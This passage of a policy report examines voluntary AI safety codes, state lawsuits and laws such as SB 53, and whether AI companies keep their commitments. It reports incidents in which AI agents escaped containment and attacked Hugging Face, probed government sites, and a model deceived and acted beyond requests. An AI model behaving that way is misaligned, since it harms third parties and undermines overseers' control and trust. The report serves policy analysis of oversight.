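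The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, hasn't publicly expelled a member. With so few members, it would lose much of its value if it expelled a leading developer, because the others would learn less about that company's models.

### When a promise deceives the public

Laws against deceptive business practices can apply to a company's voluntary promises. The US Federal Trade Commission has used these laws against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary code for moving personal data from the EU to the United States.

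In California, the attorney general can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. Private citizens can use the same law only if they lost money or property. Precise promises are the easiest to enforce this way. For example, a company that says it monitors every test has made a false statement if one test ran unmonitored.

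Florida brought the first state lawsuit of this kind against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. It accuses the company of hiding serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), and wants up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). These cases mostly concern a product and its users. A Hawaii campaigner's lawsuit is more relevant to codes of conduct, because the campaigner argues that OpenAI abandoned key safety commitments (Scientific American, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*).

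### California against OpenAI

California's lawsuit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, is the most important test so far of whether a developer's public assurances about safety can be used against it in court.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that its experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

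The rest are allegations. The attorney general's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

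OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. As of early December, no court was known to have ruled on the claims.

California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each organisation, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each of a million misled users instead, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants court orders that would change how the company works.

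The state could win without proving that OpenAI broke a promise, because it also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares.

Bonta had secured promises from OpenAI before. When the company wanted to change its corporate structure in 2025, his office negotiated concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His office had more bargaining power then because the company needed something from it.

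### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order blocking further development of the most advanced models. No ruling is known in this case either.

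The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a November securities filing in which Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They accept these warnings as true and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm.

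Developers could become less candid about their risks if their disclosures are used as evidence against them, because their lawyers will want them to disclose less next time.

### How SB 53 turns a framework into a duty

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It works as follows:

1. **Who is covered.** A frontier developer is a company that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.
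2. **What they must publish.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. All frontier developers must also publish a report with each new model.
3. **What counts as a breach.** A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, misstates its compliance, or doesn't follow its own framework. PolicyRisk notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.
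4. **What the penalty is.** A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Only the attorney general can ask for this, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains.

Suppose Aldgate's framework promises to hold back any model that lets a novice break into a hospital's network. If Heron is such a model and Aldgate releases it anyway, the attorney general can sue. But if the framework promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", the attorney general will find it very hard to prove that Aldgate broke its promise.

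A February 2026 dispute shows how much the wording of a company's framework matters. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity risk, and critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant to apply only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the question before release. Under SB 53, a judge could settle it afterwards, but only if the attorney general brought a case.

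The Hugging Face attack exposed a larger gap in the law. The state said the attack didn't meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Late changes to the bill probably help explain this. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models that companies use internally. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by technology companies.

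The maximum penalty is small for the largest developers. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

### New York's law and the threat from Washington

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. In both states, the attorney general brings cases.

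In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or testing. The laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September dealt with auditors instead. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California must set up a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. In November, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) was still examining how California should put SB 53 into practice.

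Congress could pre-empt, or override, both states' laws. The White House recommended this in March 2026 without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but in exchange it would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Those negotiations had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Congress isn't known to have overridden either law by early December.

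### Do codes delay the law or prepare for it?

Critics who think codes delay legislation can point to Congress on 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House Accord. A Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board, though *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he would keep trying. House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose conversation with Mark Zuckerberg had helped start the Accord, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

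The timing suggests that the Accord stopped a law but doesn't prove it. Everett and Gold published their report on the stalled talks that morning, before the signing, and many Republicans opposed AI regulation anyway.

The best evidence for the other side is SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which turn the frameworks that companies had promised voluntarily into legal duties. OpenAI also suggests that a company in a voluntary scheme can come to support binding rules. In September it backed California's auditing laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements. But this came after the Hugging Face attack, which may have changed its position more than any code did.

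Codes may also make a law easier to pass by making it weaker. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, and a year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. Gallagher argues that legislators had to build on the industry's existing approach to get anything passed, so the companies still decide what their frameworks contain and whether they have complied. After the attack, Wiener said that vetoing SB 1047 had been a mistake. But Newsom said he objected to the bill because it focused on the size of models, with too little regard for how people used them, so the veto isn't clear evidence that voluntary codes blocked a stronger law.

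Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who, like defenders of the Accord, doubts that legislators could write the right detailed standards today. For that reason, SB 53's lighter approach is arguably a strength.

### Does enforcement make companies promise less?

Anthropic's response to SB 53 suggests that a company can keep its detailed safety promises voluntary and make only vague ones enforceable. Anthropic already had a detailed safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, but just before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this second document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

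In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its core promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. This is weaker evidence against enforcement because the promise was in the voluntary policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, blamed competitors who were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it, said the policy had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

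Gallagher thinks a $1 million fine is too small to deter anyone. If so, the fine alone can't explain why a company would promise less. Companies may worry more about subpoenas or a judge finding that they broke the law.

A thin framework doesn't protect a company completely, since deception laws still apply to its voluntary promises. But SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a reason. One solution could be to have someone outside the company set the minimum. Gallagher compares this to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

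### What could someone in another country do?

The nonprofits' complaint alleges that an AI agent broke into an Australian government health database. Even if the incident violated SB 53, Australia couldn't seek penalties under the law. Australia could send evidence to California's attorney general, investigate under its own computer-crime and consumer laws, or stop buying from the company. The EU has a stronger option because it can enforce the AI Act against any developer that sells there.

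An Australian citizen could try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but would have to show a loss of money or property and probably a link to something the company did in California. If an agent had read their medical records but they had lost no money, they would struggle to bring such a claim. A complaint from the Australian government to the US government might not help much either, because the US government can't enforce SB 53 and has asked Congress to override state AI laws.

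## Do AI companies keep the promises they sign?

On average, the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments could show publicly that they were keeping about half of them. Of the 20 that signed at Seoul, 12 have published the safety framework they promised. Companies have the worst record on promises to stop work on a dangerous model, because at least four leading developers have weakened theirs. But in 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and cancelled a release, at considerable cost.

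### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues carried out the fullest check on any AI code, scoring each of the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. News reports and leaks didn't count. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship.

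The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with four points (13%).

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of judgements in the first round, but they would have agreed on about 50% if each had said yes at random half the time. Each of the 117 judgements they disagreed on could change a company's score by more than three percentage points.

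The differences between commitments are much larger:

| Commitment | Average score | What the companies showed |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 14 companies got full marks, many because they had nothing to mark |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on harm to society | 55% | Only two showed that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority |
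| Information sharing | 53% | Only two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven showed that they test internally, and two covered every danger on the list |
| Work on major problems | 35% | None showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

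The paper gives two figures for model weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. They differ because the detailed score table gives Palantir all three points, while the text lists it among the 11 companies that scored zero and adds that no company got full marks. Without Palantir's three points, the companies earned 8 of a possible 48, or 17%, which fits the text better. Weight security ranks last with either figure.

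Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's businesses better. The individual scores support this explanation, because being a large frontier developer seems to matter more than having signed early. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and they are the six highest scorers in the study. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average.

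### What the scores can and can't tell us

These scores measure disclosure, so a company could protect its model weights well, say nothing about it, and score zero. Scores can also be too high. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

Companies that make no audio or image models still get points for marking such content, which inflates their scores. For example, a company with 11 points out of 30 (37%) would have 7 out of 26 (27%) without the four points for marking content it doesn't produce. The eight companies that do make these models averaged 84% on the commitment to mark content, so the scoring method doesn't fully explain the good result.

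The total also weights every indicator equally. Anthropic got full marks for red-teaming, information sharing and public reports, but zero for work on major problems such as climate change and cancer. Someone who mainly worries about biological weapons would care much more about the first three.

For a foreign government, though, disclosure is close to the right measure. The 53% average roughly shows how much its officials could have confirmed from the companies' own documents at the end of 2024, even if the companies were doing more than they disclosed.

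### Who published a framework after Seoul?

According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories still had no framework in late 2025, months after the February deadline. The other 12 published theirs at different times. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit opened. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates Naver's to 2024, and those of Amazon and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to 2025. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, more than half of them in 2025.

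The number of companies that met the deadline depends on what counts as a framework. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and a fuller version six months later, so it met the deadline only if the draft counts.

There has been little sign of improvement since. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. The index covered nine companies, including two of the eight missing ones, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and neither had a framework. No full recount of the 20 is known, so one of the other six may have published a framework unnoticed.

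### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can keep the promise to publish a framework even if the framework commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, and the scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere. They supported each of their 780 judgements with quotations and reasons.

The researchers divided the criteria into four groups. The last column below shows the score a company would get if it matched the best framework on every criterion in that group.

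| Part of the framework | Median score | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, the part that depends least on unsolved science. The median score for putting a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The Seoul commitments ask companies to assign responsibility for this work, so these omissions bear on whether companies kept their promise as well as whether they met SaferAI's idea of good practice.

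Scientific uncertainty is a better excuse for some of the other low scores. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet, and they mostly described safeguards against loss of control as future research.

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge limits in their method. They scored the companies' documents, which may describe more or less than the companies do, and mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

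### A comparison with the 2024 election accord

AI companies have also made voluntary promises beyond AI safety in the narrow sense. In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord in Munich with eight commitments against deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the signatories reported over the following year.

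The companies had three chances to report on their commitments. About 85% gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who had written to them in May 2024. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's own website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Across all three, companies addressed two-thirds of their commitments on average. Some replies were specific, such as Google's account of giving €25 million to a fact-checking fund. But X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without saying what they did.

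The Brennan Center accepted all these claims without checking them, so its results are even weaker evidence of companies' conduct than Wang and colleagues' are. Its most useful finding may be that nearly twice as many companies answered a senator as answered a nonprofit. The senator asked first, before the election, which may explain some of the difference. But the difference also fits the view that companies are more willing to account for their voluntary promises to someone who could help replace those promises with a law.

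### Promises to stop

A promise to halt work on a dangerous model is the hardest kind to keep, because a rival can take the company's customers. Several companies have therefore made the promise depend on what their rivals do.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the same text, OpenAI defended the change by saying it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

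In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now says only that it would consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. The company has pointed to those competitors and said that its commitment to developing AI safely hasn't changed. Unlike many other companies' frameworks, Anthropic's still provides for outside reviews of its risk reports.

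Gallagher cites analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns.

For the July 2026 Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic nevertheless got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

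These grades are the opinions of people who already worry a lot about AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned on the subject and that several of the panel share its concerns. It also quotes Mistral's reply that the Index penalises companies for publishing their models' weights, even though customers can then add whatever controls they need. The finding about pauses depends less on opinion, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's framework.

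A company can have good reasons to make its safety promises depend on what its rivals do. In Han and colleagues' model of the AI race, signatories also act safely only when their rivals have signed. A company that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do may lose to a careless one, which then builds the dangerous system anyway.

These clauses copy only half of that model. They leave out the penalty for a company that breaks its agreement, and its lapse can instead release everyone else. Suppose five developers each have an independent 90% chance of staying careful. If their promises are unconditional, a single lapse leaves four careful companies. If one lapse frees all the others, the chance that the promises still bind anyone is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. OpenAI's clause is narrower, since it sets conditions and allows an adjustment rather than a full release. Even so, a foreign government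 that wants to know whether OpenAI will hold back a model would also have to predict what xAI and DeepSeek will do.

### Disputes over whether a company broke its word

Other companies left their promises in place, but critics say they didn't follow them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Critics said this broke the company's promise to report on significant new models. Google replied that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. The White House text requires a report for each significant release but sets no deadline, so both sides can cite it. The delay still made the report less useful as a warning, because people were already using the model.

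Another Google case is harder to explain by the wording of the promise. In February 2026 the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but not proven.

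xAI's case is the clearest, because xAI had made the most exact promise. The August 2025 version of its framework said that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model is, if anything, more dangerous when it can act on a computer. The company's later Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49%, just inside the limit. That may mean xAI took its threshold seriously, or only that it had learned to pass the test.

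In the introduction to its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards that go with the model's "High" rating, but it conceded later in the report that these might not appear to meet its framework's standard. In the dispute over the model, OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, but it said it had no robust way to test for that ability. If so, the company couldn't know whether GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, and it released the model anyway. OpenAI also claimed that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two writers on AI safety who studied the framework, disagreed.

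Gallagher's account is a poor guide to how often companies break their promises, because it comes from a watchdog that looks for violations. It has little information about the models that companies tested on time and released without complaint. It does show that xAI, which set a numerical limit, looks worse than companies whose vaguer limits are nearly impossible to break. Ranking companies by known breaches would therefore favor those with vague limits.

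### OpenAI's pauses and a cancelled model

In August 2026, OpenAI did something closer to what the Seoul commitments describe. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before, and it then found early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a level of cyberattack danger defined in its framework. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

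Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown perhaps the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that investigating the attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million in computing.

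The threshold mattered here because OpenAI had defined it in advance, reported that Astra might have reached it, and tightened its controls without waiting for proof. OpenAI might have done some of this work after the Hugging Face attack anyway, but from 7 August, when it decided that Astra might be at the critical level, it added monitoring for every use of Astra with tools.

Anthropic had reached a different conclusion about its own models four days before OpenAI's announcement. Its 186-page report argued that its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as the company followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this reversed the two companies' usual roles. Both companies could be right, since their models and safeguards differ, but outsiders can't easily tell because each company judged its own work.

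OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework that had just slowed it down. Most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, and the company says it wants to cover more of the training process. That is a reasonable aim, but a company that revises its limits just after reaching one needs to show that the new limits are at least as strict.

*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes online critics who doubted OpenAI's motives for pausing training and feared that "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Liu also reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth at the time, and that its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter. Delay does more harm to a company under this kind of pressure, so a pause is a more convincing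 sign that its safety concerns are sincere, but the company also has more reason to present a technical failure as a safety measure.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the delay lasted only weeks. Later that month it stopped training its latest models again, this time after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

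On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Observers had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold.

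This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes put safety before a release, but weaker evidence that it keeps its signed promises. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text names deception by a model as a reason to withhold it, so OpenAI may have done more than it promised. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, so a foreign government relying on official announcements might have learned of it later or not at all.

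### Did the codes change anything?

A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. All 16 White House signatories published what their models can do, but they would surely have done so without the promise, because it helps sell the models. To show that a code changed a company's behaviour, one has to know what the company would have done without it.

Comparing companies that signed the Seoul commitments with companies that didn't provides almost no evidence about the effect of signing. In the July 2026 Index, the seven signatories average 1.45 on a scale that runs to 4.3, while the two non-signatories, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, average 0.67. The gap is large, but both non-signatories are Chinese and work under different laws, and Mistral signed and scored lower than either of them. The comparison is also partly circular, because companies get credit in the Index for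 signing voluntary commitments, including the Seoul ones.

A better study would score signatories and similar companies that didn't sign, both before and after the signing. Suppose the signatories' average score rose from 40% to 60% while the other companies' rose from 35% to 50%. The signatories improved by 20 points, but 15 of those probably reflect changes across the industry, so the code might account for the other five.

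A study of whether signing a code changes companies' behavior would need non-signatories that stayed out for reasons unrelated to their attitude to safety. Very few exist, because most leading AI developers sign. The study would also have to assume that non-signatories weren't copying signatories, but staff move between these companies and read each other's papers. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code in 2025 offers a small natural experiment, but Meta must obey the same EU law as the signatories and could differ from them for many other reasons.

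A before-and-after study of the signatories alone needs no comparison group, but changes other than the signing could explain its results. Between July 2023 and the end of 2024, companies released far more capable models, faced new laws, and hired many more people, any of which could have changed their safety work. The study would need scores from several dates to show whether practice shifted soon after the signing or was already improving. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once. Researchers could apply the same indicators to archived documents from early 2023, but for secret practices, such as the protection of model weights, they would need dated budgets and plans from inside the companies.

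Companies could make it easier to check whether they keep their promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory report after about six months on what it has done to meet each commitment, partly to show whether its behaviour has changed. They praise a page on which Anthropic matches its actions to its promises, but the page doesn't show which of those actions Anthropic would have taken anyway.

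The wave of safety frameworks after the Seoul summit is the best candidate for a real effect. Companies promised a specific document by a specific date, and few had one beforehand. More than half of the known frameworks appeared in 2025, the year of the deadline. At the time of the French summit, neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's code existed in final form, so companies weren't yet complying with either. There is also no obvious commercial reason for a company like G42 or Naver to publish a document about when it would stop building its product.

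Three of the 12 signatories with frameworks had them before the summit, so the Seoul pledge can account for at most nine. The number could be lower because the EU's AI Act was already in force, and companies knew that its duties for general-purpose models would begin in August 2025. Some may also have been copying Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight signatories published nothing, so the pledge alone wasn't enough. Later improvements are even harder to attribute to the pledge, since the Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

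Even if the Seoul summit led companies to publish safety frameworks, that doesn't show it improved safety. OpenAI's August pause is the best example of a framework slowing a company down, but OpenAI had a framework before Seoul, so the pause can't be credited much to the summit. Stronger evidence would be a company that wrote its first framework because of Seoul and later held back a model under it, but no such case is known.

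Researchers could still ask the people who wrote the other nine frameworks when they started. If a draft existed before May 2024, the summit may only have set its publication date. The promise probably caused the framework if the company had neither drafted nor planned one before signing.

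## What do codes in older industries show?

The American chemical industry provides better evidence than AI for comparing companies inside and outside a code, because it has had a voluntary code since 1989 and the law requires companies to report their toxic emissions every year. The code doesn't seem to have reduced those emissions. The nuclear power industry has a much better reputation for policing itself, but that reputation is harder to test.

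### Why the chemical industry wrote a code

The Bhopal gas leak of 1984 killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code named Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

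The code listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. It specified the kind of work companies had to do but not the results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to run a programme of "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but could choose its own target. King and Lenox point out that using less office paper might have been enough to comply.

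Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for noncompliance.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they owned roughly a third of the plants because members tended to be large.

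King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. They based the weights on the size of spill that requires emergency action under federal rules, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 for the arsenic and 2 for the alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's score with the score expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

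The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about two. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped non-members more, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to them. If so, comparing the two groups understates the code's benefit.

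Because dirtier firms were more likely to join, members may also have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it has little power. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the code slowed members' improvement, and more confident that it didn't make them improve faster than non-members.

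Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for firms' choice to join, which could bias a comparison of members with non-members in either direction. Firms that struggle to reduce their pollution may join to deflect criticism, making the code look less effective than it is. It would look more effective than it is if firms join because they already plan to clean up and membership will require little extra effort.

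They solved this by looking for reasons a company might join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because of local pressure on its plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana then comes under the code too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If many plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner than similar plants outside the code, the code is probably the reason.

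In the final version of the study, published in 2013, the two economists estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-member plants. Pollution in their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of that decline. An earlier draft had found no clear average effect, which suggests that the size of the increase is uncertain. The method also assumes that what a company learns about cutting pollution in one place doesn't help its plants elsewhere, for example that Dow's experience in New Jersey doesn't help it in Louisiana.

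The same economists found a much more favourable result for accidents, estimating that membership prevented about three a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while toxic emissions mostly harm other people. If that is right, AI codes may work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights.

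The campaign group PIRG's report *Irresponsible Care* counted at least 25,188 accidents at members' plants from 1990 to 2003, with no decline over time. But it covered only members, so it can't show whether they would have had more accidents without the code.

### The code's effect on investors

Responsible Care did change how investors reacted to chemical accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others in the same line of business. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost the others about 0.3% of their value. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards. It shrank mainly when the company that had the accident was a member.

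Investors may have been right to worry less, if Responsible Care prevented accidents. Barnett and King think members' greater openness reassured people. But the industry gained this trust in years when researchers have found no sign that the code reduced pollution. A foreign government that feels reassured by an AI code could be making the same mistake as anyone who took Responsible Care membership as a sign of a clean plant.

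### What outside certification added

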